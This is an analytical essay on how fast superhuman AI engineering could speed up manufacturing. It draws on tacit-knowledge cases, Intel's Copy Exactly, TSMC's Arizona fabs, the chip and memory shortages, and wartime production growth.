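Missing records explain only part of the delay. Engineers followed the old process as well as they could reconstruct it, and the product still came out wrong. They eventually found that the original process had relied on an impurity that modern purification removed from one ingredient. The workers of the 1980s had not known about the impurity either, so they could not have warned the engineers.

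Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons has become harder as they have become more complex. Germany matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship within three to five years of its launch in 1906. China worked on a stealth fighter for about 20 years, with access to stolen American designs, and still had not matched the American F-22 by 2018. Its engines were a particular weakness. In a jet engine, a variation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole system.

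China's licensed production of a British engine, the Rolls-Royce Spey, is closer to copying a factory because the seller cooperated. Rolls-Royce sold the rights and the machinery in 1976. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, reports that people expected production to start in about ten years, but the line did not make homegrown engines until 2013. It quotes an analyst who blames a lack of the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work.

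But a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the 27-year delay. Western countries restricted arms sales to China after 1989, and Chinese firms still had to import the most complex machine tools. Gilli and Gilli treat such equipment, along with laboratories and trained staff, as a separate requirement, which they call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies, for example, learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Even if an AI system supplied all the knowledge a process required, a factory without the necessary machines would face the same obstacle.

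The gap in engines has also narrowed. A GE Aerospace executive says China is catching up fast, according to 19FortyFive's *China’s 6th Generation ‘NGAD’ Stealth Fighters Have an Engine Problem*.

Restarting production can be expensive even for the original maker. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011. A study the Air Force commissioned in 2017 estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what the whole fleet had cost to buy. Some of that would presumably pay for tooling and suppliers rather than for recovering lost know-how.

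Gilli and Gilli doubt that computers, including AI, can fill such gaps. Their best example is a problem with the F/A-18 fighter that computer models failed to predict and engineers could solve only through extensive testing. This shows that the models of the time were incomplete, but it is little evidence of how many test flights a superhuman engineer would have needed.

### Intel's "Copy Exactly"

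If nobody knows which details matter, a firm can copy all of them. Intel adopted this approach around 1991 and calls it Copy Exactly. It develops a process in one fab, then uses the same equipment and recipe in its high-volume fabs. Engineers there are not allowed to improve the recipe until yields are high. The method can carry over a helpful impurity or a short wire without anyone knowing why it helps.

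Terwiesch and Xu compare two generations of Intel's chips. In the last generation before Copy Exactly, yields dropped when production moved to the volume fabs. In a later generation that used the method, yields in the new fabs continued from the level the development fab had reached. The two generations also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect. Copy Exactly also required Intel to buy older equipment when better machines were available, and most of Intel's competitors preferred to make changes during ramp-up.

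To explain when a freeze makes sense, Terwiesch and Xu treat knowledge of the current recipe as a stock, K. Learning effort, L, adds to it, and changes to the recipe, C, make part of it obsolete:

dK/dt = aL − bC,

where a measures how easily the firm learns and b how much each change disrupts. Yield rises with K. Changing the recipe lowers the cost of processing a unit, but it also lowers the yield until the firm has learned the new version. It can therefore be best to postpone a change even if the change itself is free.

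In one of the model's numerical examples, a firm that starts with little knowledge makes no changes for the first two periods while it invests heavily in learning. Freezing the process in this way is most useful when the firm understands the process poorly at the start, learning is hard and small changes do a lot of damage. A short product life and fast-growing demand also favour a freeze, because the firm then loses more from a few weeks of low yield. The model leaves out chance events, and the Intel Foundation paid for part of the research, but the reasoning applies to any complex process.

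Superhuman engineering would raise a, and probably the starting level of K. Suppose a week of learning adds two units of knowledge and a recipe change removes six, so the fab needs three weeks to recover from each change. If AI learned three times as fast, recovery would take one week, and a shorter freeze would be enough. But AI would presumably also propose far more changes. If it proposed ten times as many, and each still removed six units, accepting them all would leave the fab worse off.

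The model suggests making those changes on a pilot line, where low yields do not lose the firm sales. The firm's best policy there is to learn and make changes at a steady pace until launch. AI could do the same, then copy the finished process unchanged to every factory.

Copy Exactly requires a factory that already works and suppliers that still sell the same machines. It also can't copy everything, because the new site has its own water, air and power supply, and mostly new staff.

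### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona, is a recent test of how well a company can move its know-how abroad. TSMC announced the project in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It broke ground in 2021, and the first chipmaking equipment arrived in late 2022. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025. He said Arizona had too few workers skilled at installing fab equipment, and that TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. In January 2024 he also postponed production at a second fab there from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

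Arizona's building unions disputed this explanation and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. The two sides reached an agreement on training and staffing that December. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, later also blamed permits, which he said made each step take at least twice as long as in Taiwan. AI could have guided inexperienced installers, but it could not have settled the labour dispute or issued the permits.

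The first fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. That was earlier than Liu had warned and in the year TSMC had first planned. Reaching volume production took about three and a half years from the ground-breaking, compared with 32 months for TSMC's fab in Kumamoto.

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said that the yield, or share of usable chips, was about four percentage points higher in Arizona than in comparable plants in Taiwan. This is the company's own figure from the early months of production. If it is right, TSMC transferred the know-how for running the process even though installing the equipment had gone badly.

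TSMC did so largely by moving people. It trained hundreds of new American engineers in Taiwan, many for a year or more, and sent experienced Taiwanese staff to Phoenix. It had also used the same family of processes in Taiwan for years. The result therefore supports Collins's finding that contact with people who can already do the work makes a great difference, but it doesn't show that documents alone would have been enough.

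*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 TSMC's first Arizona fab was contributing to profits while still increasing its output. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026, and AMD has received millions of server processors, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'*. The chips still have to go to Asia for advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one module.

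TSMC is now installing equipment in the second fab. In October 2026 Wei said volume production there would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The third fab should receive its first equipment in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth in December 2026 as part of a planned $265 billion investment, according to *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (The Korea Times, 2026).

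TSMC's first Arizona fab took about two years from the arrival of equipment to volume production. TSMC plans for the second to take less than one, although it will use a more advanced process. If it succeeds, part of the reason will probably be that it now has people in Arizona who have done the work before.

### If every chip worker vanished

In a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a more extreme case (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. He expects similar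 gaps throughout the economy, which is one reason his forecast for self-sufficient AI is decades later than Cotra's.

Nobody can run the experiment, but the length of a learning cycle gives a rough idea of how long a restart would take. At 12 weeks per round of trial and error, a fab could complete about 87 consecutive rounds in 20 years, with dozens of experiments in each. A single fab with its recipes and logs intact seems unlikely to need that many, so a restart of several years is more plausible.

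Lee's estimate is more plausible for the whole industry. If the equipment makers' staff had vanished too, a fab could not replace a failed pump or worn mirror until other people had relearned how to make them. Suppliers could relearn in parallel, but some would need chips or machines from each other. Parts would also break while people were learning to use the equipment. Relearning how to make Fogbank, a single material, took a decade in a country whose other industries were all working.

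Cotra gives two replies. First, she says AI systems will already have learned the work by then, because automating it is profitable. Lee is unsure that it would be profitable, since he thinks fabs have already automated most routine tasks and replacing the remaining workers might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. If a shortage of experts limits how fast new fabs can open, AI that could do their work would be worth far more than their salaries. The trouble in Arizona supports her argument, and Lee agrees that companies will try to automate the work.

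The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that a fab depends on thousands of components, and that training AI to make each one might not be profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover many of these tasks at once, much as language models learned many kinds of writing together. This part of her reply therefore depends on capable robots.

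Her second reply is that AI will relearn quickly by trial. It would read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar task badly at first and then improve. This reply is more relevant to new products, which have no experienced workers to learn from. As with better process models, AI would save time mostly by needing fewer rounds. If human newcomers needed 20 successive rounds of 12 weeks to restart a fab, they would take about four and a half years. An AI system that needed only five rounds would take 14 months.

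Current systems are not yet good at this kind of learning. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on some of the strongest models of March 2026 failed the hard tasks in a block-building test. The researchers suspect that the agents explore too little. Anthropic finds that newer models are getting better at controlling robots but still rarely complete a whole task that involves handling objects.

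### Can AI models plan a machining job?

Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket engine parts, has tested how well language models understand shop-floor work. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen 2025), he asked them to plan how to make a small brass part on a milling machine and a lathe, a job most machinists in a prototype shop would consider routine.

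Most of the models described the part incorrectly, missing holes and flat surfaces or adding features that were not there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still would not have worked. It proposed clamping the part by one end, machining some features and then turning the clamp to drill a hole, but the clamp would have covered where the hole had to go.

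The models also failed to account for the part flexing or vibrating under the cutting tool, since it was more than ten times as long as it was wide. When Karvonen raised this, Gemini suggested the textbook remedy of supporting the far end, but pressure from the support could have made such a thin brass part bow. A machinist might instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part. This contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts, and Karvonen says machinists learn the technique from mentors.

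That trick was unwritten, but Karvonen easily wrote it down, and models can now learn it from the essay. Much of what machinists know may be just as easy to write down, in which case asking them would be a cheap way to collect it.

A later test, Andy's *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Andy gave the models engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe and scored each plan on about 30 to 50 points. The models usually put the steps in the right order. Every model noticed when a metal bar was long enough for the part but left too little to grip. They also aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes, as a machinist would.

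The models still made mistakes that would have ruined parts. Some plans left out the support for the far end, mixed up two diameters or didn't cut far enough along the bar to separate the part cleanly. No model produced a fully working plan for the harder part. Asking the models to check their own work did not improve the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common errors.

The two tests used different parts and asked different questions, so comparing them does not measure progress directly, though the newer models do seem to make fewer basic errors. In a long plan, a small gain in reliability can make a large difference. If a plan has 40 essential points and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, 45% of its plans will work. If it gets each one right 99.5% of the time, 82% will. Both tests predate the strongest current models and are weak evidence about superhuman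 engineering, which by definition would plan such jobs better than the best machinists.

### Sensors, recordings and copied skill

Karvonen explains why physical work may be harder for AI to learn than programming. Software engineers leave behind code and a record of every change, while most of what a machinist does leaves no trace except the part. A faulty program fails within seconds, but a badly made part may fail years later. Practice is also expensive, because one mistake can damage a machine worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

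Some of the missing records may already exist. Andy suspects that the world's machine shops have a huge collection of drawings stored alongside the programs used to make the parts. Firms could add more by having workers wear cameras and sensor gloves and explain their decisions as they work. They would have to start before the experts leave, and workers may not cooperate if they expect the recordings to be used to replace them.

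Like production records, recordings of work can't show the effect of something nobody has tried. A technician who always warms up a machine for an hour may have a good reason or may just be following a habit. An AI system could test this by warming the machine up for only 50 minutes, though that might spoil some parts.

Sensors can replace some of what a machinist does by touch and hearing. A microphone can pick up a vibrating cutter, and a laser can measure a step that a machinist would feel. Touch is harder to replace, and Lee doubts that robot hands are close to human hands in sensitivity and fine control. Collier mentions the counterargument that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to compensate for cameras that see less well than human eyes. Without capable robots, AI could still instruct a person through an earpiece, but that person would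 need practice to learn how tight a fitting should feel.

To find conditions that nobody has noticed, a firm would have to measure many things that seem irrelevant. It could keep samples of every batch of material, log the temperature and humidity in every room, and have AI search for differences between a good plant and a bad one. But the AI could search only what had been measured or kept. The Fogbank engineers, for example, might have found the impurity much sooner with samples of the old ingredients.

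The biggest change would come from copying the AI itself. Human experts are slow to train, and Gilli and Gilli cite six to eight years for shipyard workers to reach 90% of their best productivity. Suppose a company has 100 experts at one plant and needs 100 at each of 20 plants. If every expert can train two newcomers in two years, the number of experts triples every two years, and the company has enough after about six years. An AI system with the same skills could start work at all 20 plants on the day they open, even if nobody, including the AI, could put those skills into words, because copying a trained model copies everything it has learned.

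The copies of the AI would still have to learn what is different about each plant. If the plants are nearly identical, a fix that one copy finds also works for the other 19. This makes Copy Exactly more valuable with AI than with human engineers, who are slower to pass on what they learn. But identical copies will also share any mistake. If the AI wrongly concludes that a cleaning step is unnecessary, 20 factories could produce faulty parts at once, so it would be safer to try each change at one plant first and wait for the results.

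## What did the 2020–2023 chip shortage show about supply chains?

A factory with working machines and skilled staff still has to stop if one essential part runs out. In 2021, carmakers left assembly lines idle because they couldn't get chips, many of which cost a few dollars or less. Bad planning caused some of the shortage, and superhuman engineering could have helped with that. But the world also had too few fabs for the older chips that cars use, and companies were reluctant to pay for more.

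### How the shortage developed

When COVID-19 closed car plants in the first half of 2020, carmakers expected weak sales and cancelled orders for chips. *Understanding the global chip shortages* (Kleinhans and Hess, 2021) describes how electronics firms quickly took over the free capacity because people working and studying at home were buying laptops and game consoles. Some Chinese firms were also stockpiling chips for fear of US export bans. Carmakers' demand for chips fell by 15% in 2020 while total demand rose by 5–9%, according to *The Roadblocks of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (Coffin, Downing and colleagues, 2022).

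Car sales then recovered sooner than carmakers had expected. US vehicle production was back at its 2019 level by July 2020, but carmakers kept few chips in stock and fabs had little spare capacity. A fab must run at about 80% of capacity or more to be profitable, and average utilisation had already reached 95% in the third quarter of 2020. By the end of the year, the lead time for the microcontrollers that run functions such as windows and fuel gauges had risen to 14 weeks, and it kept rising.

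Accidents, bad weather and lockdowns made the shortage worse. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung, NXP and Infineon plants in Texas, which stayed closed for weeks. In March, a fire damaged a Renesas plant in Japan that made many car chips. Lockdowns in Malaysia later closed plants that package and test chips. A wafer spends 12 weeks or more in the fab, so a single power cut can destroy up to 12 weeks of production.

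These accidents were probably a smaller cause than demand. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) lists chipmakers' losses from fires, power cuts and the Texas storm in 2021 that add up to about $0.7 billion, compared with $60 billion from the shortage that the surge in demand caused. The figures come from different reports and may not count the same things, and a lost chip can cost a carmaker far more than it costs the chipmaker, but the difference is large.

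In September 2021 the US government asked chipmakers and their customers for data, and more than 150 companies replied. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that customers' median stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five. The typical customer could therefore no longer wait out a three-week closure at a supplier's plant, as it could have with 40 days of stock. Median demand for these chips was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. Fabs had been running at over 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020.

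The shortage cut vehicle production most in the third quarter of 2021. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is mostly over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that it reduced output by 3.5 million vehicles in that quarter, more than 9.5 million in the whole of 2021, another 3 million in 2022, and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce puts the 2021 loss lower, at nearly 8 million. These estimates depend on how many vehicles the industry would otherwise have made. Actual world production was 80.1 million in 2021, compared with 91.7 million in 2019, according to Coffin and colleagues.

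The Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn’t Over (Yet)* (2022) reported that lead times were still growing that year and had reached as much as four times their pre-pandemic length. In October 2022, it also warned that record investment could lead to a glut. Some chips were already in glut because people were buying fewer computers and phones. Worldwide chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023, and Samsung cut its production of memory chips that April, while some car chips were still scarce.

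### How orders grow along a supply chain

Small changes in consumer demand can cause large changes in orders to distant suppliers. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, a term from managers at Procter & Gamble, according to *Improving Supply Chain Coordination by Linking Dynamic Procurement Decision to Multi-Agent System* (2010). One cause is shortage gaming, in which buyers order more than they need because they expect the seller to ration. A carmaker that needs 100,000 chips and expects to get half of its order may ask for 200,000. If every buyer does this, the chipmaker receives orders for twice the real demand, and the extra orders disappear once supply improves. Coffin and colleagues report that in 2021 some carmakers placed orders with several suppliers for more chips in total than they needed, hoping that one would deliver early.

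The effect also occurs when nobody exaggerates. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, model a firm that forecasts demand by averaging the past p weeks and orders enough to cover a lead time of L weeks. If demand varies randomly from week to week, the variance of the firm's orders is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of demand. With a 13-week lead time and a 26-week average, the ratio is 2.5. With a 26-week lead time, it is 5. Longer lead times therefore cause larger swings in orders, even if everyone is honest.

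If a carmaker, a parts supplier and a chip company each have a 13-week lead time and see only their own customers' orders, the ratios multiply to 15.6. If all three see how many cars people are buying, the ratio falls to 8.5. Halving the lead times as well would cut it to 3.6. In this model, sharing information helps a lot but leaves much of the problem, because firms still have to guess demand months ahead. The model also assumes that suppliers can always deliver, which was not true in 2021.

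### Which responses worked first

The fastest responses needed few or no extra chips. Carmakers put the chips they had into expensive models, and GM and Ford built tens of thousands of trucks with chips missing and stored them until the chips arrived. GM also sold some pickups without a fuel management module, and Tesla removed an adjustable lumbar support from the passenger seat.

Other firms looked for substitutes. A substitute chip may need different software, and it often needs a new circuit board if its pins or voltages differ. Tesla told shareholders in July 2021 that its engineers were developing and testing 19 new versions of its controllers, and Elon Musk said that they had rewritten the software for some substitute chips within weeks. Tesla delivered 87% more cars in 2021 than in 2020, though new factories explain part of that growth. Tesla already wrote much of its own software,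 so other carmakers could not easily have done the same. Still, its experience suggests that engineers can sometimes work around a shortage much faster than suppliers can end it.

Making more of the right chips took longer. The table shows when each response could have helped a carmaker that started in January 2021, calculated from durations in Coffin and colleagues and in Kleinhans and Hess. The calculation adds four to six months to make the chips after retooling, a move or an expansion.

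| Response | Time needed | Earliest help |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a feature or adapt software to an available chip | Weeks to months | Spring 2021 |
| Run existing fabs closer to capacity | Little preparation | Mostly used up by late 2020 |
| Retool a line for a chip it has made before | 4 months | Sep–Nov 2021 |
| Move production to another site | 6 months | Nov 2021–Jan 2022 |
| Add machines to an existing fab | 12–18 months | May 2022–Jan 2023 |
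| Switch to another chipmaker | At least a year, plus 6–12 months of qualification | Jul 2022–Jan 2023 |
| Build a new fab | About 3 years | Early 2024 |

These dates fit the pattern of losses fairly well. Losses peaked in the third quarter of 2021, just before the first retooled lines could have helped. US vehicle production first returned to its 2019 level in August 2022, when the first expansions were due. A new fab begun in response to the shortage would have opened after it was mostly over. TSMC's Kumamoto fab, for example, started volume production in December 2024. But the fit doesn't prove that retooling and expansion ended the shortage, because weaker demand for electronics also freed capacity in 2022.

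Running fabs closer to capacity also lengthens the queues inside them. In Kalir and Rozen's example, going from 80% to 95% load produces 19% more wafers but more than doubles the time each one takes.

Rerouting orders to another supplier was difficult for two reasons. First, a chip design depends on one manufacturer's process, so a customer of Samsung's closed Texas fab could not simply send its design to TSMC. Second, the alternative supplier could be too small. After fires at Unimicron, a large maker of the substrates that connect chips to circuit boards, some customers turned to Nan Ya, which had 6% of the world market and could not replace Unimicron's output for all of them. An AI planner might have helped one buyer find Nan Ya first, but if every buyer had used one, they would all have tried to order from Nan Ya at the same time.

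### Why firms did not build enough capacity for older chips

About 95% of the chips in an average petrol or diesel car are older types, according to figures from the consultancy Roland Berger that the Chicago Fed cites. Analysts put capacity growth for these chips at 2% a year, compared with over 10% for chips overall. Older chips sell for little, which makes it hard to recover the cost of a new fab, which can exceed $10 billion. A new fab would have to compete with chipmakers that normally make old chips cheaply on machines they paid for years ago.

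High prices during a shortage add little incentive to build a fab that will open after prices have fallen. An owner who started building in early 2021 would have missed nearly the whole shortage and opened into weaker demand. Fabs also earn more when they are full, and Kleinhans and Hess point out that customers had little reason to pay for spare capacity. Makers of substrates and packaging equipment had been cautious about expanding for similar reasons. In early 2021, packaging firms had to wait 40 to 50 weeks for more wire-bonding machines, which connect a chip to its package with fine wires.

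Carmakers could have afforded to pay more for chips. A conventional car contained about $330 worth of chips in 2019, while the average new vehicle in the United States sold for over $45,000 in September 2021. Doubling the price of every chip would have added less than 1% to the car's price. The US Department of Commerce cites an estimate that the industry lost more than $210 billion in revenue in 2021, enough to build 20 fabs at $10 billion each.

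But lost revenue overstates what carmakers would have paid to avoid the shortage. They saved the cost of the cars they didn't build and earned high margins on those they did. A single carmaker that paid for a fab would also have had to keep it busy for many years. Some carmakers have since moved toward investing in their chip supply. Ford, for example, began designing its own chips and discussed joint investment with a chipmaker. Some chipmakers now ask for prepayments or non-cancellable orders.

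### How much could superhuman planning have saved?

Carmakers bought 9.4% of the world's chips by value in 2019, so a 15% drop in their demand equalled about 1.4% of all chip sales. If carmakers had predicted the recovery and kept their orders, chipmakers would probably have needed to turn away only a small share of their other customers. But the older production lines that car chips need were especially busy, so other customers using those lines might have been affected more than average.

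Larger stocks would have helped more. At $330 of chips per car, an extra 40 days of chips for all the world's car factories would have cost roughly $3 billion. S&P Global Mobility's estimate for 2021 implies that the industry lost about 11% of the cars it would otherwise have made. If every type of chip had been 11% short, the extra stock would have lasted about a year. But the shortage was concentrated in certain types, and the extra stock of a type that stopped arriving altogether would have run out after 40 days. Carmakers didn't need superhuman engineering to hold larger stocks. Toyota held more of the important chips and kept its plants running much longer than most competitors, although in September 2021 it too had to cut its planned output by about 40%.

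Buying extra chips in 2021 would have made the shortage worse, so an AI planner would have had to persuade firms to buy them in 2019, when chips were easy to get and most managers were trying to keep stocks low.

Information sharing would have helped chipmakers recognise duplicate orders. The Commerce Department found that chipmakers often didn't have a clear view of demand and that customers often didn't know where their chips came from. An AI system could trace every part of a car back to its fab within days if suppliers let it see their records. Kleinhans and Hess doubt that transparency would do much by itself, since it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for spare capacity. Transparency could still help get the available chips to the plants that needed them most.

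Superhuman engineering could probably have done more with redesign. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* uses a model to show that shortages cost more when each chip can serve only one product. GM plans to use 95% fewer types of chip. If it replaced 20 types with one, and demand for each type varied independently by 20%, demand for the shared type would vary by only about 4.5%, so a much smaller stock would be enough. This wouldn't have helped much against a surge that raised demand for all types at once.

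An AI system could have rewritten a controller's software and redesigned its board within days, and tested many combinations in simulation. This wouldn't have required capable robots, but somebody would still have had to make the boards and test them at up to 150°C. If AI had halved the year it takes to switch chipmakers, and qualification had still taken six to 12 months, the first chips from a new maker would have arrived in the first half of 2022, six months earlier but still after the worst losses. AI would have saved more by preparing and qualifying alternatives before 2020, so that carmakers could switch at once.

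None of this would have created more wafer capacity, which the Commerce Department identified as the main bottleneck. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that early AI systems of roughly human ability or somewhat better would not immediately solve "logistical problems that thousands of smart humans have been working on for decades". The shortage supports this view for new fabs, since governments and companies had money and strong reasons to hurry. But the industry already knew how to hold more stock and qualify second suppliers, and hadn't done so because of the cost. Better planning could have shown managers that this cost was small compared with the risk.

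Nobody seems to have divided the lost vehicles among these causes. Good preparation before 2020 could perhaps have prevented most of carmakers' losses in 2021. Superhuman planning that began in January 2021 would probably have prevented a much smaller share, mainly through substitute chips and better allocation. The benefit to all chip buyers together would have been smaller still, because fabs were already full and many of the extra chips for cars would have been diverted from other products, such as laptops.

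### The memory shortage of 2025–2026

A second shortage began in 2025, when companies building AI data centres started buying far more memory chips. It mainly affects DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. AI processors use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, which needs more wafer capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, dominate the DRAM market.

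So far, higher prices have produced little extra memory. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, citing the research firm Counterpoint. That implies the average price was about 4.5 times as high. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*.

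The manufacturers first responded by moving capacity to the products that AI companies buy, which left less for everyone else. Other buyers have raised their prices or redesigned their products. Apple charges $100 to $500 more for its laptops, and Motorola halved the storage in its newest Edge phone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*.

Memory makers have much stronger reasons to expand than the makers of old car chips had. They are among the world's most profitable companies, and customers are signing contracts of up to five years and prepaying 25–30% of the cost, which shifts part of the risk of a glut to the buyers. Some customers may also share the cost of new factories. Yet Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by only 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Hindustan Times reports that the memory shortage is likely to last at least until new factories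 open in 2028.

So even when customers pay in advance, supply takes years to catch up. Construction and equipment delivery cause much of the delay, but perhaps not all of it. The manufacturers lost money in the glut of 2023 and may prefer to expand cautiously while scarcity keeps prices high. Outsiders can't easily tell how much faster the manufacturers could build if they wanted to. Faster engineering would not remove any delay that comes from caution.

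By late 2026, prices were rising more slowly, but supply had not recovered. TrendForce, another research firm, expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to the Russian site Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. Long-term contracts limited the price of nearly half of the memory sold. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites unnamed industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with growing capacity unless the figure refers to what is left for smaller customers.

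The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese firm that builds memory modules, expects the worst shortages between late 2026 and mid-2027 and does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix expects supply to remain tight through 2030. Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts and order early. There were also signs in November that data-centre construction might slow, in which case the new factories of 2028 could cause another glut.

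AI developers can respond faster than the factories by using less memory. If better software let a data centre do the same work with a fifth less memory, the memory it has could support 25% more work, a gain slightly larger than a year of the planned growth in capacity. Superhuman engineering might produce such savings within weeks, without robots or new machines. But the developers would probably use much of the spare memory to run more AI, so phone and car makers might get little of it.

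## How fast has output grown when money and urgency were no limit?

Memory makers are expanding slowly even though customers are paying in advance. Wartime factories expanded much faster because governments bought everything the factories could make and could order other industries to give up workers and machines.

### Six demand shocks

Denain and Rivière collected six wartime cases to estimate how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For each case, they compare the factor by which output grew per year before and after demand jumped. Output that grows by a factor of m each year doubles every 12 × ln 2/ln m months, which is how the doubling times in the table are calculated.

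| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after, months | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 | 1.2 |
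| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 | 1.7 |

Their main result, that a demand shock makes the yearly multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, comes from the last column. Four of the six cases fall in that range. Rubber is far above it and drones are below it.

US synthetic rubber production grew from almost nothing. The country had relied on natural rubber until Japan captured most of the plantations, and it then built a synthetic rubber industry in four years. The drone multiplier of 1.32 is puzzling. Production of FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, grew from small workshops to over 2 million a year, which should give a much higher multiplier. The figure may include other kinds of drone, since world output of all drones, about 16 million a year, has been growing at nearly the same rate.

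The ratio also depends heavily on how fast output was growing before the shock. US tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year, so its ratio is only 1.7 although its growth was among the fastest. Shell production had been flat, so the same ratio describes much slower growth.

### From wartime growth to robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Applying the range of 1.4 to 2.2 gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Reaching 30 million would require output to grow more than fivefold a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases. If output grew 2.8-fold a year, as US fighter production did, it would reach about 4.4 million.

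The supply of parts caps production at a lower level. A typical humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes about 3 million a year that are precise enough. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the output of 2025, if humanoid makers get all of them. The supply of cycloidal gearboxes, another type, sets the same limit. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run out at 1.25 million humanoids a year and planetary roller screws at 1.5 million, though the true limits may be higher because manufacturers publish little about their output. Making 3 million humanoids would therefore require expanding several supply chains at once.

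Gearboxes are easier to scale than chips, since they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise gearbox output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Allowing for this and for the time to build factories, they arrive at these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate at end of 2030, achievable | Yearly rate at end of 2030, more ambitious |
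|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

They call the 1.5–3 million humanoids "clearly achievable". But if output kept doubling every nine months from 200,000, it would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030 without any shock. Either that growth would have slowed anyway, which is likely because so few buyers have a practical use for humanoids so far, or the estimate is very cautious.

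Like their factory build times, these figures assume ordinary human engineers. They also mostly leave out robots that build more robots. A forecast for superhuman engineering would therefore have to add its effects to this baseline.

AI could help by redesigning the robots, which would not require capable robots to begin with. If AI found a design with three planetary gearboxes instead of six, the supply of those gearboxes would be enough for a million humanoids instead of 500,000. The supply of cycloidal gearboxes would still limit the total to 500,000, so the design would have to use fewer of those too. Simpler hands would also help, and robots with simple grippers have already done some precise tasks with better software.

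### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan was the most ambitious attempt to build bombers the way cars were built. It made the B-24, which Consolidated Aircraft had already developed and which first flew in December 1939, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*.

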